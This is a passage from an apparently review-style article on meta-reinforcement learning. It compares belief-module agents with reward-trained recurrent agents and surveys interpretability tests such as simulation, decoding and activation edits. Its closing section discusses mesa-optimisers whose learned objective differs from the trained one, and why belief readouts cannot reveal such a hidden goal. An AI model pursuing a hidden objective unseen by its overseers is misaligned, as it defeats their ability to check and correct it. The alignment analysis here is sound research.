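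The locomotion results were closer. The recurrent hypernetwork won by a wide margin on the half-cheetah and the ant that had to run forward or backward. It also won on the half-cheetah with target speeds, but by a small margin that may be noise, since there were only three seeds. The walker has 65 physical parameters that vary between tasks, and Beck and colleagues expected task inference to help there. TI learned slightly faster, and TI Naive ended slightly higher. But both were among the worst on the gridworlds and the half-cheetah that runs forward or backward, so no task-inference variant did well everywhere.

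In a Minecraft task, the agent sees a red or green signal and then walks through 16 rooms, earning 0.1 in each room for passing a column on the correct side. At the end it must turn left or right according to the signal, and it receives 4 for the correct turn and −3 for the wrong one. A meta-episode consists of two episodes. To save computation, Beck and colleagues ran only two agents on this task, with four seeds each. VI+HN learned to get through the rooms but did not reliably learn the final turn, while the recurrent hypernetwork reliably adapted within two episodes.

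On ML10, a Meta-World benchmark with ten training tasks and five held-out ones, the recurrent hypernetwork succeeded in 17.2% of test attempts and VI+HN in 13.9%, a difference well within the noise. In a 2022 study, VI+HN had seemed better, with a mean return of 23.9. When Beck and colleagues reran that experiment with three new seeds, the returns were 32.8, 3.3 and 18.9, a mean of 18.4. A single comparison with three seeds on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence about which method is better.

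The comparison between the recurrent hypernetwork and VI+HN is the most direct test of the belief module, because both agents have a hypernetwork and differ mainly in that module. The agent without the module won or tied nearly everywhere. The plain RNN was weak on the locomotion tasks and failed completely in some environments, so the early papers were probably right that recurrent agents in their original form did poorly. But the cause was at least partly how their memory was connected to the policy.

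### Later contests

Since 2023, researchers have built stronger agents of both kinds, but their comparisons rarely isolate the effect of the belief module. In most comparisons, the researchers who designed the new agent also chose the settings for the baselines.

*Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer encoder-decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning* compares CRAFT, an agent with a separate belief module, with RL², the gradient-based MAML, VariBAD and SDVT on ML10. CRAFT's belief module is a transformer that reads only states and rewards and learns by prediction, with no gradient from the policy. SDVT extends VariBAD by splitting tasks into subtasks and also training the policy on invented mixtures of them. On the training tasks, CRAFT succeeded in 69% of attempts, SDVT in 66% and VariBAD in 45%. On the held-out tasks, CRAFT succeeded in 19%, SDVT in 24% and VariBAD in 10%. CRAFT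 also did better than RL², although that was RL² without a hypernetwork.

Ten months later, a black-box agent did much better on the held-out tasks. Najar, Hasani and colleagues (2026) at Sharif University of Technology built METTA, an agent with two levels of memory. Within an episode, its memory is a small network whose weights change by a gradient step at every time step, while the rest of the agent stays fixed. At the end of each episode the agent stores a summary, and an attention layer later picks out the relevant summaries. The whole agent trains on reward alone. METTA succeeded in over 50% of attempts on the held-out tasks of ML10 and of the larger ML45, where it led the other agents by up to about 40 percentage points.

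The baselines were RL², MAML, PEARL, VariBAD and three transformer agents, TrMRL, ECET and AMAGO. Each ran with five seeds and the same number of interactions, but with the default settings of its public code, the kind of unequal tuning that Beck and colleagues had criticised. The result is still a large advance on this benchmark, but it does not show whether belief modules help, because METTA also beat RL² by a large margin and neither agent has one.

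Hwang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *MATE*, did not include a task-inference agent at all. The researchers, from Seoul National University, the company Saige and the institute UNIST, compared types of memory. MATE turns each transition into a vector and adds up the vectors:

$$m_t=\sum_{i=1}^{t}E(x_i).$$

MATE's encoder $E$, policy and critic learn together from reward. On four locomotion tasks, MATE did about as well as an LSTM and a small transformer. It did better than both on the training tasks of ML10, but Hwang and colleagues did not test it on the held-out tasks. In T-Maze, the agent has to pick up a clue and use it at the end of a corridor. MATE kept its score at every length from 200 to 600 steps, while the LSTM fell behind at 600. Those scores are the better of two runs. MATE is good evidence that a reward-trained memory can be very simple, but not that such a memory beats a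 belief module.

Meng and colleagues report the largest margin in favour of explicit task inference. Their system reached its accuracy on four robot bodies with 38 million interactions, compared with 160 million for MELTS, which also infers the task explicitly. They also compared it with RL², PEARL and CEMRL. But this is not a like-for-like test either. The system has task labels and separate motor controllers, and the formula for its speed and position commands is given the target value, which the baselines have to infer from rewards.

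### What the scores do not measure

In most of these benchmarks, an agent can identify the task while losing little reward. In the locomotion tasks, for example, dense rewards quickly reveal it. Suppose a half-cheetah first runs the wrong way for 10 of its 200 steps. Ignoring the time it needs to turn around, it loses about 10% of the possible return. It guesses wrong in only half of the tasks, so the average loss is about 5%. Nearly all the remaining differences between agents must come from how well they run. The Minecraft agent also loses no reward by getting its signal, and the difficulty is remembering it.

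Even ML10 leaves the agent little to infer, because the observation includes the position of the goal. The agent only has to find out what kind of task it faces, for instance whether to open a door or push a ball. To test how much this matters, Najar and colleagues switched off updates to METTA's within-episode memory. The success rate on ML10 hardly changed. On a pushing task with a hidden goal, the agent without updates had a much lower success rate in the first episode and had not fully caught up after 25 episodes.

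A few of the tests do require a search. One is a 7-by-7 maze where the agent receives a reward only at the goal. METTA visited 45% of the open space, compared with 33% for TrMRL and 25% for ECET. TrMRL covered the same ground in consecutive episodes (100% overlap). VariBAD learned this task more slowly than METTA. Najar and colleagues suggest that sparse rewards give VariBAD too little evidence to update its belief until it finds the goal. That is at most part of the reason, because an empty cell is also evidence about where the goal is, and VariBAD learned to use such evidence in its own gridworld. Najar and colleagues did not measure VariBAD's exploration, so its slower learning could have other causes.

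Even in these searches, the agent never has to give up reward for a clue, as it does in the oracle bandit, because it learns about the task by visiting places where the goal might be. The active version of T-Maze comes closest, because the agent first has to fetch the clue. MATE learned to do so, and the transformer did worse there than in the version where it only has to remember the clue. Kuo and colleagues found that only agents with predictive modules succeeded in other tasks that require active information seeking, so rankings by return on the usual benchmarks may not carry over to such tasks.

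### Why memory trained on reward can be enough

One explanation for these results is unstable gradients. In Ni and colleagues' experiments, the critic's gradient apparently overwhelmed the actor's when the two shared a network. Beck and colleagues found a related problem in the plain RNN, whose policy receives the current state only through the memory and so has to stay very sensitive to it. They measured this sensitivity on the walker as the size of the gradient with respect to the memory's output. It was largest for the two worst agents, the plain RNN and a recurrent hypernetwork with a standard initialisation. This is a correlation on a single task, and they call it preliminary.

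They also tested a plain RNN, without a hypernetwork, whose policy received the state as a second input. This agent matched the recurrent hypernetwork on the ant and on the half-cheetah with target speeds, but did worse on the other tasks. Part of the hypernetwork's gain over the plain RNN therefore comes from giving the policy the state directly, which takes very little code. All the task-inference agents in the comparison already had this input, so a plain RNN without it would have been at a disadvantage regardless of any benefit from the belief module.

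Another explanation is that a recurrent network has to learn that the order of the transitions is irrelevant to the belief in an MDP, while a sum ignores the order automatically, as PEARL's product of Gaussians does. Hwang and colleagues show that MATE's sum can hold exactly the Gaussian belief that PEARL computes. Each transition contributes its mean divided by its variance, and one divided by its variance. For the two transitions in the PEARL example, with means 1 and 2 and variances 1 and 0.5, the contributions $(1,1)$ and $(4,2)$ add up to $(5,3)$, which gives the same mean of $5/3$ and variance of $1/3$. But MATE's policy receives the whole sum rather than a sample from the belief, and training can lead the sum to store something else.

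Hwang and colleagues also prove that a sum can contain everything an optimal policy needs if the memory has $2nT+1$ components, where $n$ is the number of values in a transition and $T$ is the number of steps. For a robot with 17 state variables and 6 motor commands, $n=41$, so the theorem requires 16,401 components for 200 steps. Their agents had 256, which is too few for the theorem to guarantee that the trained agents store enough.

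A reward-trained memory can also leave out whatever does not affect the best action. In the gridworld with dense rewards, an agent can move up or right until the reward stops improving, without working out where the goal is. A module that estimates the task has to work that out. Reward training has a disadvantage in long meta-episodes, however. *RL³* (Bhatia, Nashed and Zilberstein, 2023) trained a transformer version of RL² on random MDPs like those of Duan and colleagues. With more than 500 steps per task, its score fell relative to an agent that knew the task. When the model also received estimates of each action's Q-value in the current task, computed by an ordinary reinforcement learning method, the score kept rising with more steps. These estimates summarise the whole history but are not a belief about the task, so a separate belief module is not the only remedy when a reward-trained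 memory handles long histories poorly.

The last explanation is that the reward and task-estimation losses conflict. Beck and colleagues trained the memory on both at once in the gridworld with a hidden goal. Every combination earned less than training on reward alone, with or without a hypernetwork, but more than the task-inference agents. Zintgraf and colleagues had already found that letting the reward gradient into VariBAD's encoder could help or hurt, depending on the task.

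The gridworld result is not conclusive. Beck and colleagues compared the memory's output, which the policy also used, directly with the task label. An additional output layer would have left the memory more freedom. The drop was also nearly the same whether the task loss had a weight of 10% or 50%, although a simple conflict between gradients should do less damage at the lower weight. A conflict between losses also cannot explain why agents with separate modules earned less than the recurrent hypernetwork, because their designs avoid it by blocking the reward gradient from the module.

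## What a belief module shows about the learner inside the agent

A separate belief module gives researchers an explicit estimate of the task to examine, whether or not it improves reward. A black-box agent has only activations with no assigned meaning. How much researchers learn from the module depends on whether its estimate matches the exact belief and on how the rest of the agent uses it. They can measure the match on tasks small enough to solve exactly.

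### Comparing an agent with the exact solution

An agent with a memory and fixed weights is a state machine. A function $g$ computes the next state from the current state and the latest input, and a function $f$ produces the output, such as a choice of arm. A Bayes-optimal agent has the same form, and its state is the belief or a few numbers that determine it. For two independent arms with rewards of 1 or 0, the state needs only four counts, the number of pulls and the total reward for each arm.

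Mikulik and colleagues used this common form to compare trained recurrent networks with exact solutions. Machine $M$ simulates machine $N$ if some map $\phi$ translates the states of $N$ into states of $M$ so that, for every state $s$ and input $x$ that can occur,

$$\phi\big(g_N(x,s)\big)=g_M\big(x,\phi(s)\big),\qquad f_N(x,s)=f_M\big(x,\phi(s)\big).$$

The left equation requires the translated machine's state transitions to match the original's, and the right equation requires the outputs to match as well. If each machine simulates the other, the two are computationally equivalent.

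Trained networks never meet these conditions exactly, so Mikulik and colleagues measure how close they come:

1. They feed both machines the same histories and record the state of each after every step.
2. They train a small neural network to serve as $\phi$, predicting one machine's state from the other's.
3. On new histories, they compute the mean squared error of the predicted states, which is the state dissimilarity $D_s$.
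4. They insert the translated states into the other machine and compare its outputs with the original ones. This is the output dissimilarity $D_o$. For bandits they compare the rewards earned, because several policies can be optimal.
5. They repeat all of this in the opposite direction.

Translating the agent's state into the exact belief fails if the agent has forgotten something that matters, while the reverse translation fails if the agent's memory holds details that don't matter.

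For example, suppose a network that predicts coin tosses stores the numbers of heads and tails and also, needlessly, the last toss, as 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The exact state is just the two counts, so it is easy to compute from this memory. But the last toss can't always be recovered from the counts. Two heads and one tail can occur in three orders, and the last toss is heads in two of them. The best guess for the stored value is therefore 2/3, and no map from the counts can have a mean squared error below $2/3\times 1/3$, or about 0.22, in this case.

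Mikulik and colleagues trained LSTMs on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, each 20 steps long. The exact solutions matched the trained networks' behaviour and also simulated their states and outputs well. When the networks were used to simulate the exact solutions, the output dissimilarity was not always small. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks have different states for histories that lead to the same belief, such as heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads. Training does not penalise the networks for keeping these states separate.

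### Why decoding alone is weak evidence

A common shortcut is to train a decoder that predicts the belief, or the true task, from the agent's hidden state. Zintgraf and colleagues suggest such a decoder for VariBAD's simulated robots, where the belief cannot be drawn as a map. A decoder tests only whether the hidden state predicts the belief or task, not the reverse, and it leaves out the agent's outputs.

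Even an untrained network can pass this test. Mikulik and colleagues found that in the bandit tasks, networks with random weights often had a state dissimilarity as low as that of trained ones. They attribute this to a "reservoir effect", in which a large random recurrent network maps nearly every history to a different state, so the state encodes the whole history in scrambled form. A flexible enough decoder can compute the belief from that state, but then the decoder does the inference rather than the agent. Kuo and colleagues saw the same effect in the recurrent layers of their untrained agents.

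Decoding is more informative when researchers repeat it throughout training. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (2022) measured the mutual information between hidden states and beliefs, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. During training, it rose for variables that mattered for the best action and fell for those that did not. A recurrent network with fixed random weights would not produce that pattern. But the pattern is still a correlation and does not show how the policy uses the information.

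### Two matched agents on six kinds of task

Kuo and colleagues applied the two-way comparison to two agents with nearly the same architecture. In both, a recurrent layer of 256 units feeds a bottleneck layer of 4 to 16 numbers, depending on the task, and the policy receives only the bottleneck. One agent is RL², trained entirely on reward. In the other, the predictive agent, the bottleneck contains the means and variances of a latent vector, as in VariBAD. Two decoders use that vector to predict the next observation and the next reward, whereas VariBAD's decoder predicts the whole meta-episode. The predictive agent's recurrent layer learns only from this prediction objective, not from reward as in RL². The decoders make training 30 to 40% longer.

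Kuo and colleagues used the Bayes-optimal agent to generate the histories for every task, including bandits, and trained each agent at least five times. Mikulik and colleagues instead used histories generated by their trained networks.

| Task | Steps | Hidden from the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit | 40 | reward probability of each arm |
| Dynamic bandit, three versions | 300 | current state of each arm, which changes over time |
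| Stationary Tiger, two versions | 20–30 | which door the tiger is behind |
| Dynamic Tiger, two versions | 30–40 | the same, but the tiger sometimes moves |
| Oracle bandit | 6 | target arm |
| Latent goal cart | 30 | whether the goal is at +1 or −1 on a track |

In the dynamic tasks, the hidden quantity changes within a meta-episode, so the belief is about the current hidden state rather than a fixed task.

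Tiger is a standard test of information gathering. The reward is 10 for opening the door with the treasure, −100 for opening the door with the tiger, and −1 for listening. Listening indicates the correct side with probability 0.8 in the easier version and 0.7 in the harder one. Opening a door has a positive expected reward only if the agent's probability that the treasure is behind it exceeds $100/110$, or about 0.91. If the tiger stays put, two agreeing sounds raise this probability to 0.94 at an accuracy of 0.8, but only to 0.84 at 0.7. In the dynamic version, the tiger changes sides with probability 0.1 at each step, so older sounds become less informative.

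Both agents came close to the Bayes-optimal return on most of the tasks. Only the predictive agent solved the other two, the oracle bandit and the dynamic Tiger with an accuracy of 0.7. On the oracle bandit, RL² learned to pull the oracle first but did not use its answer consistently.

Despite that failure, black-box agents can solve the oracle bandit. Wang and colleagues' network did so in 2016, with a separate input for each reward value, whereas Kuo and colleagues' agents get a single number and have to learn that 0.7 means arm 7. The RL² baseline is also a plain recurrent network whose policy receives only the bottleneck. Beck and colleagues had found a similar arrangement weak, and Kuo and colleagues did not test a recurrent hypernetwork.

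The two agents had different states even on tasks where their returns did not differ. The table gives the state dissimilarity of the bottleneck after training, multiplied by 100, for some of the tasks.

| Task | Agent to belief, RL² | Agent to belief, predictive | Belief to agent, RL² | Belief to agent, predictive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit | 5.41 | 1.77 | 5.38 | 0.81 |
| Dynamic bandit, identical arms | 0.19 | 0.21 | 2.38 | 1.09 |
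| Stationary Tiger, accuracy 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 4.51 | 2.97 |
| Dynamic Tiger, accuracy 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 6.27 | 1.78 |
| Oracle bandit | 6.45 | 0.08 | 51.29 | 2.33 |
| Latent goal cart | 2.35 | 0.24 | 30.51 | 13.16 |

The predictive agent's bottleneck matches the exact belief more closely than RL²'s when the comparison covers both decoding the belief from the bottleneck and predicting the bottleneck from the belief. On the two Tiger tasks in the table, however, the belief can be decoded from RL²'s bottleneck at least as accurately, so a decoder alone would favor RL². The predictive agent's advantage there appears when predicting the bottleneck from the belief, because RL²'s bottleneck holds details that the belief does not determine. Even the predictive agent's bottleneck matches the belief loosely on the cart, the only task with continuous observations and actions.

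### Transfer and ablations

Kuo and colleagues also tested whether a better match helps on unfamiliar tasks. They trained both agents on the dynamic Tiger with an accuracy of 0.7 and tested them at 0.8 without further training. The predictive agent's return was −15.94, and RL²'s was −25.56.

This result is weaker evidence than it looks because RL² had not learned the training task well, so part of the gap was there before the transfer. The task also makes it hard to see the benefit of a good belief. An agent that listened at every step and never opened a door would get about −15.7 over 30 steps and −17.4 over 40, using Kuo and colleagues' discount factor of 0.95. The predictive agent's return is in that range, so the comparison may mostly measure how often RL² opened a door too early.

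In a second test, the agents trained first on oracle bandits whose target was always one of arms 1 to 5, then on bandits whose target was one of arms 6 to 10. The predictive agent learned the new set significantly faster.

One of two ablations let the reward gradient into the recurrent layer, in addition to the prediction objective, and brought no consistent improvement. In the oracle bandit, this variant's error from belief to bottleneck was 4.18, compared with 2.33 for the standard predictive agent and 51.29 for RL². Since RL² also receives the reward gradient, the prediction objective must account for most of the difference between RL² and the standard predictive agent.

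Removing the KL term had larger effects, even though its weight is only 0.01. In the oracle bandit, the error from bottleneck to belief rose from 0.08 to 24.4, and the output dissimilarity when exact beliefs replaced the agent's own states rose from 3.3 to 59.3. Results on the hardest Tiger task also got much worse and varied widely between runs. On the cart, however, the error from belief to bottleneck fell from 13.16 to 3.22 without the KL term. These mixed results justify no more than Kuo and colleagues' conclusion that suitable regularisation "may help" to produce compact beliefs.

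### Where the match ends

Kuo and colleagues regard histories from the Bayes-optimal agent as a stricter test, because they test the match under optimal behaviour. In the oracle bandit, though, the optimal agent pulls the oracle first, so these histories contain only eleven beliefs, one that gives all ten arms equal probability and ten that are each certain of a different arm. They never include a belief with nine candidates left, which would follow a miss on an ordinary arm. A good match on these histories therefore doesn't show that the module would track a gradual search correctly.

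The match also holds only in the bottleneck. In the predictive agent's recurrent layer, the error from belief to agent was 21.4 in the two-armed bandit and 39.3 in the oracle bandit. The corresponding errors for RL²'s recurrent layer were 11.4 and 53.7, so in the simpler two-armed task the predictive agent's memory was further from the exact belief than the black-box agent's. Since the recurrent layer carries information from one step to the next, the predictive agent updates a less compact memory and computes a new belief from it at every step, rather than storing a belief and applying Bayes' rule to it. VariBAD's encoder is built in the same way.

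A belief module is trained to predict, so a close match to the exact belief confirms that the training worked. This does not show that a network trained only on reward has a similar belief. In these experiments, RL² came close to the optimal return on most tasks even though its states matched the belief less well, so good behaviour does not require a compact belief. To learn what a black-box agent stores, researchers have to examine that agent, as Mikulik and colleagues did. Their results suggest that such agents store the information contained in the belief, plus extra detail.

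### Does the policy use the belief?

In VariBAD and in Kuo and colleagues' agent, the policy has no memory and gets information about the past only through the belief vector. If the policy adapts, it must therefore use something in that vector, but not necessarily the part that a person reads. One version of VariBAD performed well in its gridworld although its decoded map was wrong for some of the cells the agent had visited.

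The link is looser in agents whose designers did not force the policy to read a belief. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, an open language model, in a small grid with a key, a locked door and a goal. The model saw the whole grid as text, so the belief was about its current position and the state of the key and the door. They decoded this belief from the model's activations, estimated from its choices how much it valued each state, and calculated how much less valuable each action was than the best action under the decoded belief. On average, this gap fell from 0.467 before the model reasoned in text to 0.268 afterwards. The decoded belief became less certain during the reasoning, so a sharper belief cannot explain the improvement. In three examples, the model correctly stated that a direction was blocked and moved that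 way anyway.

The size of the gap is only a rough measure because it depends on the estimated values, which predicted 45% of the model's held-out actions after reasoning, with four actions to choose from. The examples of the blocked direction do not depend on those estimates, and they show that a model can have the right information and still not act on it.

A direct test is to give the agent a wrong belief and watch what it does. Step 4 of the simulation procedure is similar in that it replaces the agent's state with a translated exact belief. But that belief is always the correct one for the history, so a policy that ignored its input would pass.

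Experiments of this kind have been done on networks that predict. In *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), a transformer learned to predict sequences generated by interacting agents. Replacing its internal belief about one agent with the belief from a different sequence shifted its predictions to what Bayes' rule gives for the inserted belief. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) describes a similar result for language models and points out a confound. A belief about the source of a text largely determines the next word, so an edit to the belief may change the output because it has altered the prediction directly. The paper therefore also reports edits that change the belief but leave the next-word probabilities the same, and these still had a distinct effect inside the model.

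For agents trained on reward, the clearest edits to memory involve plans. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies an agent trained to push boxes to targets in the puzzle Sokoban. The experimenters found directions in the agent's memory that encode where it and the boxes will move. When they wrote a worse route into the memory, the agent planned that route and followed it.

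The closest experiment on meta-reinforcement learning is in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026). They trained RL²-style recurrent agents on mazes and video games, and found that once an agent has adapted to its task, its hidden state settles into a stable loop whose shape depends on the task. When they disturbed the hidden state or the environment, the agent left the loop briefly and soon returned to it. But these disturbances did not insert a particular wrong belief, so the experiment does not test whether the policy acts on the task information in its memory.

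Okcu and colleagues' edits had less effect than those in Sokoban. They could decode information well from some of the language model's activations, but altering those activations gave them only limited control over its actions. Transplanting part of the reasoning text from another decision did redirect the model. How easily information can be decoded from activations is therefore a poor guide to how much those activations control the model's actions.

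Nobody appears to have published an experiment that edits the belief module of an agent like VariBAD and records the resulting behaviour. A lasting edit would have to change the recurrent layer, because the network computes the next belief from that layer and an edit to the bottleneck alone would last one step. The edit should also leave the next action unchanged, to rule out the possibility that it has written an action into the network. In the stationary Tiger with an accuracy of 0.8, the experimenter could raise the agent's probability that the treasure is on the left from 0.5 to 0.8 before the agent has heard anything. A good agent would still listen, because opening the left door at 0.8 would lose 12 points on average. If the agent uses its belief, it should then open the left door after hearing fewer sounds that agree with that belief than an unedited agent would need.

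### What the policy pursues

A belief does not determine the policy's objective, even when the policy demonstrably uses that belief. In the oracle bandit, the posterior sampler and the Bayes-optimal agent have the same exact belief but choose different arms. A wrong belief can still be informative about the objective. When BOReL's training data were ambiguous, its decoded belief correctly showed that the agent had mistaken the first point it reached for the goal.

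Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, show how training can change an agent's attitude to uncertainty. They point out that a meta-trained agent acts as if it held beliefs, though it need not compute any. They then change the environment during training so that its outcomes depend on how much the agent values them:

$$\rho(o\mid a)\propto T(o\mid a)\,e^{\beta V(o)}.$$

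Here $T$ gives the true probability of outcome $o$ after action $a$, $V$ is the agent's own estimate of the outcome's value, and a negative $\beta$ makes good outcomes rarer. Suppose one box always gives a reward of 0, and another gives 1 or −1 with equal probability. An agent that maximises average reward is indifferent between them. With $\beta=-1$, the risky box gives 1 about 12% of the time in training, for an average of −0.76, so the agent learns to take the safe box and is risk-averse relative to the true probabilities.

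An observer who saw only the agent's choices could not tell whether it dislikes risk or expects bad luck. A belief module trained on the same data would help, because it would give the winning outcome a probability of 0.12 instead of 0.5, which points to the altered training. But the module would show nothing unusual if the difference lay in the policy's objective, for instance if the designers had subtracted a penalty for variance from the return. Since the policy's gradient does not reach the encoder, two policies with different objectives could share one encoder, and their belief readings on the same history would be identical.

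This limit matters for the question of whether training can produce an optimiser with aims of its own. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective it represents. A trained network that does this is a "mesa-optimizer", and its objective may differ from the one its training rewarded. The paper describes the recurrent agents of Wang and colleagues and of Duan and colleagues as closer to mesa-optimisation than any other machine learning research of the time. But its definition depends on internal structure, not behaviour. State-machine simulation cannot show whether an agent meets this definition, because it compares the states between steps and the outputs but not the computation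 that leads from a state to an output. A network that stores the exact belief and looks up each action in a table learned during training would match the exact solution as well as one that plans ahead. Updating a belief is not itself a search for high-scoring options. The two-way match is therefore good evidence of learned inference but little evidence of learned optimisation.

A belief module reveals even less about a learned optimiser's objective. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent rewarded for reaching doors in training mazes where every door is red. It may learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and its behaviour in the training mazes would be the same. If the agent had a belief module with a reward decoder, the decoder would learn to predict where the environment gives rewards, so it would mark the doors in either case. To find out which the policy seeks, a tester would have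 to put the agent in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, and watch where it goes.
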